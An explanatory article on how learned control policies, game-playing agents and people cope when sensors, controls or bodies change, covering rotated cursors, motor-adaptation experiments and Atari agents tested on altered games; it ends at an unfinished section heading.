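# How learned policies fail when their controls, tools or body change

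## What a change of interface is, and how its effect is measured

Learned controllers usually train with one fixed set of sensors and controls, and many fail when an engineer replaces part of that set, even though the task has not changed. For example, in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) trained a neural network to swing up a pole hinged to a moving cart and hold it upright. At every step, the network received five numbers (the cart's position and speed, the cosine and sine of the pole's angle, and the pole's turning speed) and returned one, the push on the cart. When they shuffled the order of the five numbers and changed nothing else, the average score over 1,000 test episodes fell from 593 to 38.

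The shuffle removed no information, so anyone who knew the new order could have put the numbers back and recovered the old score. Tang and Ha also built a controller that does not depend on the order of its readings. It passes each reading, together with the previous push, through the same small network and combines the results using a learned weighted average. It scored 472 before the shuffle and 471 after it. Its starting score was lower than the fixed-order controller's because it needs some steps of each episode to identify which reading is which.

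A *policy* is a learned rule that turns what an agent observes into what it does. The *interface* is everything between the policy and the task, including the sensor readings or text that reach the policy and the controls or software tools through which it acts. The *embodiment* is the physical body a policy controls, including its joints, its grippers and the positions of its sensors. For a language model that works as an agent, the interface is mostly software. Engineers call it the *harness*, the program around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, feedback and memory. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) separates *task competence*, knowing what has to be done, from *interface competence*, being able to do it through a given harness. The shuffled cart controller seems to have kept its task competence and lost its interface competence, but experiments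 are needed to test whether the two are separate inside a trained network.

### The policy between two translations

A policy observes the state of the world, s, only through an observation o = E(s), where E stands for the cameras, sensors or text that encode the state. The policy π outputs a = π(o), and D, which stands for the motors, the game controller or the program, decodes this output into a physical or software action u = D(a). The whole chain is u = D(π(E(s))). A change of interface replaces E or D while π and the task stay fixed.

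Shuffling the cart's readings changes only E. A new gripper changes D, and often E as well, because it looks different in images from a wrist camera. A change of body can also change how the robot responds to the same motor command, as when the new arm is heavier. It is convenient to count that response as part of D.

If the new sensors scramble the old observation in a reversible way, software that unscrambles it before it reaches the frozen policy restores the old behaviour exactly. Reversible changes on the output side can be corrected in the same way. In *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026) built such a layer for a robot skill. They froze the skill and trained a second network that sets a multiplier and an offset for each number the skill reads or sends out. They were studying scenes with more objects than the skill was trained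 on, but their analysis also covers altered devices. If a sensor that used to report z now reports 2z + 3, a multiplier of ½ and an offset of −1.5 recover z, and a layer of this kind can undo any constant recalibration of sensors or motors. It cannot help where the observations do not reveal which correction is needed, as with two cubes of equal size and different friction, or where no command produces the required movement, as with an arm already stretched straight. Undoing a shuffle, which is reversible but moves numbers between channels, takes a matrix rather than one fixed multiplier and offset per channel.

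Whether a swap matters depends on the policy's inputs. *Reward as Observation* (2026) describes policies whose only inputs are their reward and their actions. When the experimenters swapped the colours of the image, performance necessarily stayed the same, because these policies don't receive the image. E did not change for them, even though an engineer would consider the new image drastically different.

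### A rotated cursor

The effect of a mismatch on a policy that keeps correcting itself can be worked out by hand. Suppose a frozen policy moves a cursor towards a target. At each step it orders a movement straight at the target that covers a fraction k of the remaining distance. The device, however, rotates every movement by an angle θ. The old gap, the movement and the new gap form a triangle whose first two sides have lengths 1 and k (taking the old gap as the unit) with the angle θ between them. By the law of cosines, each step multiplies the distance by

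√(1 − 2k cos θ + k²).

For k = 0.5 this gives:

| Rotation θ | Distance multiplied at each step by | Steps until under 1% of the starting distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.50 | 7 |
| 30° | 0.62 | 10 |
| 45° | 0.74 | 16 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 33 |
| 75° | 0.996 | 1,040 |
| 90° | 1.12 | never |
| 180° | 1.50 | never |

The multiplier reaches 1 where cos θ = k/2, which is about 75.5° for k = 0.5. Below that angle, the cursor still spirals in to the target, but more slowly. Above it, each correction moves the cursor farther from the target, so it spirals away.

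The policy has no representation of the rotation, but it still reaches the target because it receives the new position at each step and recomputes its direction. With a rotation of only 30°, a policy that observed its position once and then moved the full distance without feedback would end up 52% of the original distance from the target. Feedback therefore hides small mismatches, but the policy still fails when the mismatch is large.

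Recording only success or failure can hide the effect of a rotation. When the policy has 50 steps to arrive, it scores perfectly at 0°, 45° and 60°, then fails completely at 75°, even though the underlying mismatch grows smoothly. A tester who stopped at 60° would report no effect from a change that had made the policy nearly five times slower. With a limit of 20 steps, failure begins somewhere between 45° and 60°. The tolerance also depends on the size of the policy's moves. With k = 0.1 it can handle rotations up to about 87°, but with k = 1 only up to 60°.

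Control theorists have proved related results for real machines. *Convergence of Hybrid Visual Servoing as a Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that a robot steering by camera still reaches its goal from any start in a certified region as long as a measure of relative direction error stays below 1 throughout that region. If only the speed is wrong, the robot still reaches its goal at any speed between zero and twice the intended speed. The rotated cursor also has a practical counterpart. In *Camera Frame Misalignment in a Teleoperated Eye-in-Hand Robot* (2021), an operator steers a robot arm through a camera mounted on the arm, and the camera's picture is rotated relative to the operator's controls. The proposed correction rotates the camera frame back, which is the simplest form of the unscrambling step in the previous section.

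People differ from the frozen policy because they learn. In *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control* (Yang, Cowan and Haith, 2021), people given a cursor rotated by 90° at first strayed far outside the target's area, but within one session they compensated for about 72.5° of the rotation. People also aim better at 180° than at 90° or 135°, according to *Manually Acquiring Targets from Multiple Viewpoints Using Video Feedback* (2022), whereas the frozen policy diverges fastest at 180°.

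### Equivalent and degrading changes

An *equivalent change* alters only how information is presented and how outcomes are reached, leaving the same information available and the same outcomes reachable. The shuffled readings and the rotated cursor are both equivalent changes. A *degrading change* removes information or abilities, so some loss is unavoidable on any task that needs them. If a policy fails after an equivalent change, the fault lies in what it learned, because a full score was still possible.

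A tester can check equivalence, at least in software. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrite a language-model agent's *tool schema*, the declared names, arguments and grouping of the functions the model may call. They merge several functions into one, split one into several, rename them, or nest their arguments. A decoder (D in the formal picture) translates every call in the new schema back into the original actions. Before testing any model on a variant, they write the correct solution in the new schema, run it, and accept the variant only if the decoded actions match the original solution. Any later drop in success therefore comes from the interface.

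This check establishes that a full score is possible, but it doesn't establish equal difficulty. Some of their variants spread a single action over several dependent calls (open a transaction, write the arguments one at a time, commit), and each extra call is another chance for error.

Degrading changes are easy to find in robotics. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested *vision-language-action models*, which are robot policies built on a vision-language model that map camera images and an instruction to motor commands. Success fell to nearly zero when every camera was blacked out, but this isn't evidence of a defect in the policies. When only the external camera was blacked out and the wrist camera still worked, three of the models succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. On the action side, *CAPABLE* (2026) locks a robot arm's joint, adds friction or restricts the range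 of motion. An arm with more joints than the task needs may reach its goal another way, so how much of the loss is unavoidable depends on the task.

Many swaps fall between equivalent and degrading, so classifying them requires measurement. For example, a camera moved to the other side of a table shows mostly the same scene, but the arm may now hide the object at the moment of the grasp.

### Zero-shot loss, relearning and the final level

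A *zero-shot* test measures how well a policy performs on the new interface or body without any training or practice on it. This is the result usually reported, but it doesn't measure how hard the lost performance is to recover. A policy might score zero at first and recover within minutes, or lose a little and never regain it. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, separates three measures of transfer between tasks: the initial gain in performance, the training time needed to reach a set threshold, and the final level of performance. The same measures can be used for a change of interface.

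*ASPECT* (2026) reports scores before, during and after further training for one altered observation. A policy trained to find a blue box in a simulated room scored 2.80 when the target became a yellow duck. It scored 8.00 after 20,000 steps of further training on the duck, and 10.00 once training had converged. The recovery is some evidence that the policy had learned something general about finding things in rooms, which someone who saw only the 2.80 might doubt. Measuring how much the old training contributed would require training a fresh policy for the same 20,000 steps.

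Further training takes two main forms. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate recorded examples by raising the probability it assigns to each successive piece of them. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the recordings include the harness's own messages, so the model learns the format of one interface along with how to solve the task. *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial, with a reward for success. In their version, each update raises the probability of attempts that did better than the average of a group of attempts at the same task through the same harness.

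The size of a loss also depends on how it is calculated. Absolute loss is the score before the change minus the score after it. *Retention* is the score after the change divided by the score before it. When Fei and colleagues moved the external camera in a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the model OpenVLA fell from 76.5% success to 1.1%, and a variant of its successor that uses only the external camera fell from 95.3% to 16.8%. The successor variant did worse by absolute loss (78.5 points against 75.4) but much better by retention (17.6% against 1.4%). The rankings differ because a policy cannot lose more points than it started with, so OpenVLA could lose at most 76.5.

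Retention is the better guide to how much of a skill survived, but it is misleading when random behaviour already earns points. If random play scores 20 and a policy drops from 80 to 20, its retention is 25% even though none of the skill remains. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) correct for this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by subtracting a random player's score from both numbers before comparing them. They measure the random score separately on the original and altered games.

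### What a fair test needs

The simplest control is to run the same policy again on the old interface, because scores vary between identical runs, especially for language-model agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that results varied for six pairings of a coding agent with a language model, each run 52 times with the data, prompt, budget and machine type fixed. A loss counts as an effect of the new interface only to the extent that it exceeds this variation. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that on hard coding tasks, switching to a new harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning with the old one.

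A test also needs a ceiling, which is the score of a policy trained on the new interface from the start. Suppose a policy's score drops from 80 to 40 when its gripper loses a finger, and a policy trained with the damaged gripper reaches 50. Then the missing finger accounts for 30 of the 40 lost points, and failure to adapt accounts for the other 10. Without the second policy, all 40 would look like a failure to adapt. The ceiling is an estimate, and a poorly trained comparison policy will make the first one look more adaptable than it is.

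A large loss that remains after both controls may mean that the policy relied on a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what makes the action right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts more broadly, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. An agent that plays the video game Pong by reading the ball's height off the opponent's paddle has learned a shortcut, because the paddle only tends to follow the ball. The cart controller is a different case. It relied on the third number being the cosine of the pole's angle, which it was in training, and the task depends on that quantity. Both policies fail when the interface changes, so the drop in score alone does not distinguish them, but changing one cue at a time can.

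Comparisons between agents and people should match the amount of practice, but they seldom do. Blüml and colleagues let their human players train on an Atari game for 10 to 15 minutes, while most of their agents had trained for 200 million frames, about 38 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. The agents therefore had far more time to learn the details of one version. The people had years of experience with other games and devices, and they could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. A human score from such a session reflects both the skill that carried over immediately and what the player learned during the session. To separate the two, an experimenter has to give people and agents the same amount of practice on the new version and record their scores both immediately after the switch and at the end.

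## How people adapt to altered devices

Psychologists who study motor learning usually record both scores, because they log every movement after a change, starting with the first. The oldest experiments use prism goggles, whose wedge-shaped lenses shift everything the wearer sees to one side. Someone who puts them on and reaches quickly for a cup misses it on that side. The misses shrink with repeated reaches until the hand lands on the cup. When the wearer takes the goggles off, the next reaches miss on the opposite side, which psychologists call an *after-effect*. Hermann von Helmholtz, the German physicist and physiologist, described this sequence in the 1860s.

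The goggles are an equivalent change because the wearer can still see and reach the cup. The after-effect is evidence that practice changed how the wearer turns sight into movement, because a wearer who had only decided to reach farther to the left could stop as soon as the goggles came off.

### Three minutes with a rotated cursor

Most later experiments replace the goggles with a cursor that moves at an angle to the hand, because the experimenter can set that angle exactly. *Learning of Visuomotor Transformations for Vectorial Planning of Reaching Trajectories* (Krakauer, Pine and colleagues, 2000) describes an experiment in which people slid a hand-held pointer across a tablet, with a shield hiding the arm and a screen showing the cursor. After some practice with a normal cursor, the experimenters rotated its movement by 30° for 144 reaches. The first reaches missed by the full 30°, so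 people showed no zero-shot compensation. By the end, those who practised with a single target had cancelled 81% of the rotation. A tone signalled a new movement every 1.25 seconds, so the whole block took about three minutes.

These people improved by starting the next movement in a different direction, not by steering the cursor back during a movement, which is what the frozen policy with the rotated cursor did. They had been instructed not to steer back, and their paths stayed nearly straight while the errors shrank.

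People learned a narrower skill than the score suggests. After practising in one direction, they also compensated at other distances along the same line, and a group trained on a 60° rotation still compensated when the experimenters changed their arm posture. But compensation dropped steeply for targets in other directions. Only people who had practised in eight directions compensated fully in the directions between them. They also needed more movements to adapt, because an error in one direction improved later movements only in that direction.

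People adapted differently to a change of scale than to the rotation. When the cursor moved 1.5 times as far as before, they overshot by 46% at first, but after practising with one target they applied the new scale at every distance and in every direction. Testing only the practised target would have missed this difference, because recovery there was similar for both changes (81% for the rotation and 89% for the scale).

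### Correcting a fraction of each error

A short equation reproduces the general shape of these learning curves. Let θ be the rotation and xₙ the correction, in degrees, that a person applies on movement n. The error is then eₙ = θ − xₙ, and the next correction is

xₙ₊₁ = A·xₙ + B·eₙ.

B is the fraction of each error added to the correction for the next movement, and A is the fraction of the existing correction that carries over. The table uses the illustrative values A = 0.98 and B = 0.1, with a 30° rotation that ends after movement 40.

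| Movement | Rotation | Correction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 0° | 30° |
| 2 | 30° | 3.0° | 27.0° |
| 6 | 30° | 11.8° | 18.2° |
| 11 | 30° | 18.0° | 12.0° |
| 21 | 30° | 23.1° | 6.9° |
| 40 | 30° | 24.8° | 5.2° |
| 41 | 0° | 24.8° | −24.8° |
| 51 | 0° | 6.9° | −6.9° |

The correction levels off near 25°, short of the full 30°. At that point, a person forgets 2% of the 25° between movements and learns 10% of the remaining 5°, both of which equal 0.5°. The after-effect follows from the same equation, because the person begins movement 41 with the old correction still in place.

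Krakauer and colleagues needed the sum of two curves, one fast and one slow, to fit most individuals' learning. They suspected that the fast component came from a deliberate strategy, and later experiments separated it from the slow one.

### Deliberate re-aiming and automatic recalibration

Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006), in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, tested how a conscious strategy interacts with unconscious adaptation. Eighteen people, in two groups, moved a cursor to one of eight targets spaced 45° apart, and the experimenters then rotated the cursor by 45°. After two misses, they explained the rotation to one group and told them to counter it by aiming at the neighbouring target. This group's errors disappeared at once, but then returned and grew as the cursor drifted from the correct target towards the one they were aiming at. When the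 experimenters told them to drop the strategy and aim straight, they missed by 19° rather than the full 45°, because they had been learning the rotation without noticing. They all later described their frustration at getting worse.

This result suggests two processes with different goals. In *explicit re-aiming*, a person chooses a different aiming point to hit the target. *Implicit recalibration* reduces the gap between where the person aimed and where the cursor went, even when hitting the target depends on that gap. In a control test without rotation, people who aimed at the neighbouring target went back to normal within one movement, so re-aiming alone left no after-effect.

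Mazzoni and Krakauer's conclusion that people learn rotations purely implicitly now looks too strong. In *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, Taylor and Ivry (2011) ran the practice for longer and found that people eventually changed their strategy to offset the drift. In *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task*, Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry (2014) measured the strategy directly. Sixty people made 320 reaches with a 45° rotation, and half of them named a numbered landmark before each reach to show where they meant to aim. The difference between that aim and the hand's actual direction gave the implicit part of the learning.

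The reported aims jumped around at first and then settled, while the implicit part grew slowly and smoothly. By the end, the implicit part had reached about 34° in people who saw the cursor throughout each movement and 26° in people who saw it only at the end. Deliberate aiming made up most of the rest. When the experimenters then removed the cursor and told everyone to aim straight at the target, the hands of all four groups still veered off by 21.5° to 31.5° on average. The people who had never reported an aim also had after-effects well short of 45°, so they had probably been re-aiming too, unprompted.

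More practice doesn't seem to remove this limit. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, Wilterson and Taylor (2021) trained people on five consecutive days, and the implicit part still levelled off. However, the exact split in degrees is less certain than it looks. In *Revisiting the explicit-implicit additivity assumption in visuomotor adaptation*, Chen and Taylor measured the explicit and implicit parts separately in 58 people. The two parts did not add up exactly to the total correction, although people with more of one tended to have less of the other.

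The split also explains what people keep from one session to the next. They usually learn the same rotation faster the second time, an effect called *savings*. *Reexposure to a sensorimotor perturbation produces opposite effects* attributes the whole benefit to re-aiming. Implicit recalibration was weaker the second time, and the after-effects were smaller. Faster relearning is therefore poor evidence that the automatic part of a skill has improved, because the person may have remembered where to aim.

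### Mirror reversal

Error correction works under a rotation because each correction shifts the next reach in roughly the right direction, but under a mirror that swaps left and right, the shift is in the wrong direction. *Mirror reversal and visual rotation are learned and consolidated via separate mechanisms* (Telgen, Parvin and Diedrichsen, 2014) illustrates this with a target 20° to one side of the mirror line. If the target is on the right and a person reaches 20° to the right, the cursor goes 20° to the left, and the error is 40°. If the person corrects by a tenth of the error, as in the equation above, the next reach goes 4° farther right, the cursor goes 4° farther left, and the error grows to 44°. Ignoring forgetting, each movement multiplies the error by 1.1 under the mirror and by 0.9 under a rotation, so a learner who faces a mirror has to stop using this rule.

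Telgen and colleagues gave 15 people a mirror reversal and another 15 a 40° rotation. Both changes required the same 40° shift in hand direction, and each person made 1,440 altered reaches over two days. A buzzer sounded whenever someone took longer than 385 milliseconds to react. At first, the rotation slowed reactions by 45 milliseconds and the mirror by 145. Accuracy depended on reaction time with the mirror, but not with the rotation. People using the mirror reached the right way when they reacted slowly, but when they reacted fastest they reached towards where the target appeared, which was wrong. By the second day they could be accurate at shorter delays, though they were still less accurate when they rushed.

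Researchers tested reactions too fast for deliberate control. In the middle of a reach, the cursor jumped 1.5 cm sideways, and a robotic handle measured how hard the person pushed back. With a normal cursor, the push began after about 110 milliseconds. When the cursor's movement was mirror-reversed, 61 people kept pushing the wrong way, which made the error larger. On the second day, the later part of their push switched to the correct direction, but the part between 130 and 200 milliseconds was still wrong at the end. When the cursor's movement was instead rotated by 60°, 18 people corrected the same reaction almost immediately.

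In contrast to these results, another experiment found that people learned mirror reversal quickly. *Distinct learning, retention, and generalization patterns in de novo learning* (Gastrock, ’t Hart and Henriques, 2024) tested 32 people on both a 30° rotation and a mirror reversal. They learned each within 90 movements, with no clear difference in learning rate, but with the mirror they were slower to start moving and differed more from one another. The two studies probably disagree because of time pressure. In the second, people saw the target and waited for a signal before moving, so they had time to work out the reversed direction. An experimenter who measures only accuracy and lets people take their time could therefore conclude that they have mastered the mirror when their fast reactions still follow the old mapping.

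Half the participants in that experiment received instructions about the change and half did not. Both groups showed a clear after-effect from the rotation, but neither showed one from the mirror. In an online version, 48 people came back after three days or more and still had the mirror skill, and they could use much of it with the other hand. Telgen and colleagues found that people who learned the mirror began the second day better than they had ended the first, while those who learned the rotation had forgotten some of it. People seem to recalibrate an existing skill for a rotation but build a separate one for a mirror, which they can stop using without disturbing the old one.

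Yang and colleagues tested this idea with a task that leaves little time for planning. Ten people with a mirror reversal and ten with a 90° rotation followed a target that moved unpredictably, mixing slow drifts with wobbles of up to about two cycles a second. The mirror group learned to follow the slow part of the motion, but their responses to the fast part never reversed. On average, their hands lagged behind the target by 191 milliseconds more than before the change. Re-aiming adds about 300 milliseconds to each movement, so they probably weren't re-aiming repeatedly. The experimenters concluded that these people had built a new controller, a process called *de novo learning*.

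The rotation group may have done some of this as well. They compensated for far more of the rotation than their after-effect of 32.4° explains, and they too did better with slow motion than with fast. So the type of change does not determine which kind of learning a person uses, and people seem to need both kinds for a large rotation.

People can build a new controller without remembering the practice. In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner described a patient, H.M., who could not form new long-term memories after brain surgery. He practised tracing a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, and improved normally over three days.

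### New skills and brain-computer interfaces

Some devices require coordination that a person has never used. In *De novo motor learning of a bimanual control task over multiple days*, Haith, Yang and colleagues (2021) had people steer a cursor with both hands through an unfamiliar mapping. The hand movements were ordinary, and people knew how the mapping worked because the experimenters had explained it, but at first they could not choose the right movement fast enough. After four days they controlled the cursor almost as well as a normal one.

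That gap is a reason to be cautious about claiming that people can get used to any device. Howard and Alvarez-Hidalgo (2026), in *Task-relevant haptic feedback improves asymptotic performance in de novo arm control acquisition*, point out that many studies have examined fairly simple changes of movement or vision, and that researchers know less about how people learn entirely new mappings. People may assemble new skills from movements they can already make. Gabriel, Mushtaq and Morehead (2024), in *De novo sensorimotor learning through reuse of movement components*, had people draw cursor paths by tensing an unfamiliar combination of muscles. In the first of five sessions, participants could already produce every muscle output they used in the last, and they improved by learning which one to use and when.

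Brain-computer interfaces allow a more direct test, because the experimenter decides how neural activity moves the cursor. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Constraints on Learning*, recorded from several dozen neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys. The activity of neurons there tends to rise and fall together, so about ten shared patterns described most of it. The researchers then changed the mapping from activity to cursor movement. The monkeys learned within hours to use new mappings that they could control by combining the existing patterns. They made much less progress in a day with mappings that required the neurons to fire together in ways that broke those patterns.

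The definition of an equivalent change is hard to apply here. In principle, neural activity could move the cursor to every target under both kinds of mapping, but the monkeys couldn't readily produce the activity the second kind needed. For these animals on that day, the second kind was close to a degrading change. Oby, Golub and colleagues (2019), in *New Neural Activity Patterns Emerge with Long-Term Learning*, introduced such mappings gradually over several days, and the monkeys learned them by producing new patterns of activity. A one-day experiment would therefore have underestimated what the monkeys could learn.

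### Practice with many devices

An adult's experience with other devices could help them learn a new one in two ways. The new device may resemble an old one, or the person may have learned how devices tend to differ. Braun, Aertsen and colleagues (2009), in *Motor Task Variation Induces Structural Learning*, tested the second possibility by having people practise with a cursor whose rotation kept changing at random. Rotations to the left and right cancelled out, so no single correction could have helped. Yet compared with people without this practice, they later learned a new, fixed rotation faster and had less trouble switching between opposite rotations.

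The explanation is that they had learned the form of the change, which is why the effect is called *structural learning*. A general linear mapping from hand to cursor on a flat surface is a table of four numbers:

cursor right = a·(hand right) + b·(hand forward)
cursor forward = c·(hand right) + d·(hand forward)

Someone who knows nothing about the change has to find all four numbers, a, b, c and d. In a rotation by θ, the angle determines all of them (a and d are cos θ, and b and c are sin θ with opposite signs). Someone who expects a rotation therefore needs to find only θ, and can almost work it out from a single clear error.

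This advantage may depend on deliberate thought. *Structural Learning in a Visuomotor Adaptation Task Is Explicitly Accessible* (Bond and Taylor, 2017) repeated the varied practice and measured where people meant to aim. People who had practised with many rotations adapted faster to a new one, but the benefit came from deliberate re-aiming, with little or no contribution from implicit recalibration. Practice with changes of scale helped less with a rotation, which fits the idea that people had learned a particular kind of change.

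People can also keep several skills ready and switch between them, as they do with everyday tools. Schween, Taylor and Hegele (2018) caution in *Plan-based generalization shapes local implicit adaptation to opposing visuomotor transformations* that one kind of evidence for this ability is ambiguous. People who learn two opposite rotations at once and show a different after-effect for each may have stored two separate mappings, or they may have adjusted a single mapping in two places. The second is possible because recalibration centres on the point where a person aims, and the two rotations call for different aims.

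A stronger claim is that the brain treats a tool as part of the body by extending the *body schema*, its running estimate of the body's size and position. Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura (1996) trained monkeys to pull in food with a rake. Some neurons that responded to objects seen near the hand also began to respond to objects along the rake. Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues (2009) found that after people used a mechanical grabber, they reached with their bare hands as though their arms had grown longer. Nicholas Holmes reanalysed earlier experiments in *Does Tool Use Extend Peripersonal Space?* (2012) and argued that a tool draws attention to its tip, which can explain many of the effects without any extension of the space around the body. This objection is weaker against the changed reaches, because people made them after putting the tool down. But even those reaches don't establish that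 an altered body schema makes people good with tools.

### A video game with altered controls

Laboratory cursor experiments isolate one change, but a person with a new device usually has to work out the task at the same time. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a small platform game where a character has to fetch a key and reach a door. Most of their altered versions changed only how things looked, but three changed how the character moved or responded. The researchers recruited 120 new players for each version and told them nothing about the goal.

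Players took 1.8 minutes on average to finish the original game. They took about 3 minutes when the arrow keys worked in reverse, and about the same when the experimenters rotated the whole game window by 90° so that gravity pulled sideways. In the third altered version, the ladders looked normal, but to climb one a player had to press the up key and then alternate between left and right. Players took 3.6 minutes to finish this version, and their average number of deaths rose from 3.3 to 6.

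Reversed keys slowed players by a little over a minute, which is small compared with the two days of mirror practice that left fast reactions uncorrected. But much of the game, unlike a test of fast reactions, lets a player who knows the keys are reversed pause on a safe platform and choose the opposite key. Players also died more often with the reversed keys, perhaps at moments when they couldn't pause. The ladders slowed players more, even though every key worked normally elsewhere, probably because players had to discover a sequence that nothing on the screen suggested.

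These times, like the human scores in the Atari study by Blüml and colleagues, combine the first failure with the learning that followed, because the clock ran from the first key press until the player reached the door. The experimenters ran a learning agent only on versions with altered appearance, so there is no agent score for reversed keys. They also played a much harder version themselves, with hidden visual cues, reversed gravity and randomly reassigned keys, and found it extremely difficult to finish even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

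On their first attempt with an altered device, people often do no better than a frozen policy, as with the reaches that missed by the full 30°. Their recovery is hard for a learned policy to match, at least when their old corrections still point roughly the right way. But the three minutes of practice in that experiment came after decades of moving an arm and, for most people today, years of using mice, keys and touchscreens. A policy trained on a single interface has had no comparable chance to learn how interfaces vary.

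## Game-playing agents with altered games, controls and sensors

Video games suit experiments on narrowly trained policies because a researcher can change one detail of a game and leave the rest unchanged. Most of this work uses the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The standard agent receives the last four frames of the game as small greyscale images and responds with a joystick command. It trains on one game at a time, and its weights stay fixed during testing.

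### Editing a game through its memory

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so Blüml and colleagues' software, HackAtari, changes the games while they run by overwriting cells in the console's memory. One variation gives Pong a lazy opponent that stands still until the agent has hit the ball. HackAtari reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and, whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, writes the opponent's previous vertical position back into memory. Other variations recolour objects, remove enemies, stop traffic or load a different maze.

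Most of the variations make the game easier, or at least no harder for a person. The researchers chose them so that if an agent failed, the cause would probably be a fault in what it had learned rather than added difficulty.

Six agents that learn from pixels played 17 games with 32 variations (the paper's main text gives 30, but its tables list 32). The agents were DQN, which estimates how many points each action will eventually bring; three refinements of DQN; PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly; and IMPALA, which learns from many copies of a game running in parallel. None had trained on an altered version, so their scores on the variations are zero-shot. All six did worse on the variations overall. The table gives average scores before and after some of the changes, along with human players' scores.

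| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, enemies removed | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
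| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

Recolouring is the closest this study comes to changing a sensor, because the game itself plays as before. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of blocks, PPO kept only about 1% of its score when the paddle and ball turned red. When all the blocks turned red instead, it scored slightly more than before (413 against 391). The red ball was probably still visible in the greyscale picture, because IMPALA still scored 76. PPO's play seems to have depended on the brightness of the paddle and ball, the two objects it most needed to follow.

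In Freeway, a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic. With all the cars stopped, PPO made 8 crossings instead of 31, and DQN made none. But when the cars were stopped at the edge of the screen, PPO made 39, so its failure in the first variation must depend partly on where the cars stood.

Agents fail in Kangaroo for a different reason. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to her captive joey while monkeys attack her. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) points out that punching monkeys earns more points than rescuing the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. When HackAtari removes the monkeys, every pixel agent scores close to zero, because these agents had learned to punch monkeys rather than rescue the joey. When the experimenters added a reward for approaching the joey, their object-based agents completed the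 level.

### How fair is the comparison with people?

Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 of the games and one variation of each. The paper gives both 134 and 128 as the number of participants. According to its appendix, 160 people finished, and the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing, missed a phase or reported technical trouble, which left 128. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes in a recorded session, and then played the variation for 15 minutes.

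Measured relative to a random player's scores, people's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell by about 5% on Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and by 37% on Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers suggest that players were tired by then, or had learned safe routes that didn't exist in the new maze. Even on Ms. Pac-Man, people lost less than the best pixel agent, which lost about two-thirds of its score.

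IMPALA held up best of the pixel agents, but it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. Nine of these losses are clear from the raw scores. The tenth appears to be Bowling, where IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62. That rise counts as a loss only because the random player in the study's tables outscored IMPALA on both versions of the game and improved by more.

The comparison favours people in several ways. Everyone played the original first, so they had more practice by the time they reached the variation. No group played the original twice to measure how much scores rise from practice alone. Unlike the agents, people could also learn while playing the variation. Some may not have had to work out what had changed, since the sample instruction page, for Freeway, told the player in advance that all the cars were stopped. The researchers later asked participants to identify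 the change, so other pages may have revealed less.

Many players were also beginners with plenty of room to improve. In Boxing, they scored slightly below a random player on both versions, so they had no measurable skill to lose. In the best-known result about the lazy Pong opponent, PPO's score collapsed from 18 to −15, but the average participant scored −15 even against the normal opponent.

Comparing raw scores instead of percentages avoids part of this problem. IMPALA outscored the human players on 12 of the 15 original games, but on only 5 of the altered ones. People overtook it after less than an hour of play, on games where it had trained for the equivalent of weeks.

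Some variations also change how many points are available, which makes scores hard to compare with those from the original game. In the altered version of Asterix, even a random player's score rises from 219 to 2,063. IMPALA's score rises 68-fold, from 3,543 to 240,218, but the increase doesn't measure a change in skill. A fair comparison would require an agent trained on the variation from the start, which the study doesn't include.

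In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors, where PPO can complete 100 million training steps in under an hour. They repeated the zero-shot test with PPO on 15 of the rebuilt games and again found that performance dropped on most modifications, including some that only replaced the pictures of objects. They warn that some modifications are not meaningful tests because they change the goal or the best strategy.

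The human scores are therefore weak evidence about how quickly people adapt, but the evidence that the agents fail doesn't depend on them. An agent whose Breakout score falls from 391 to 4 when the ball changes colour has learned something narrower than how to play Breakout.

### The Pong shortcut

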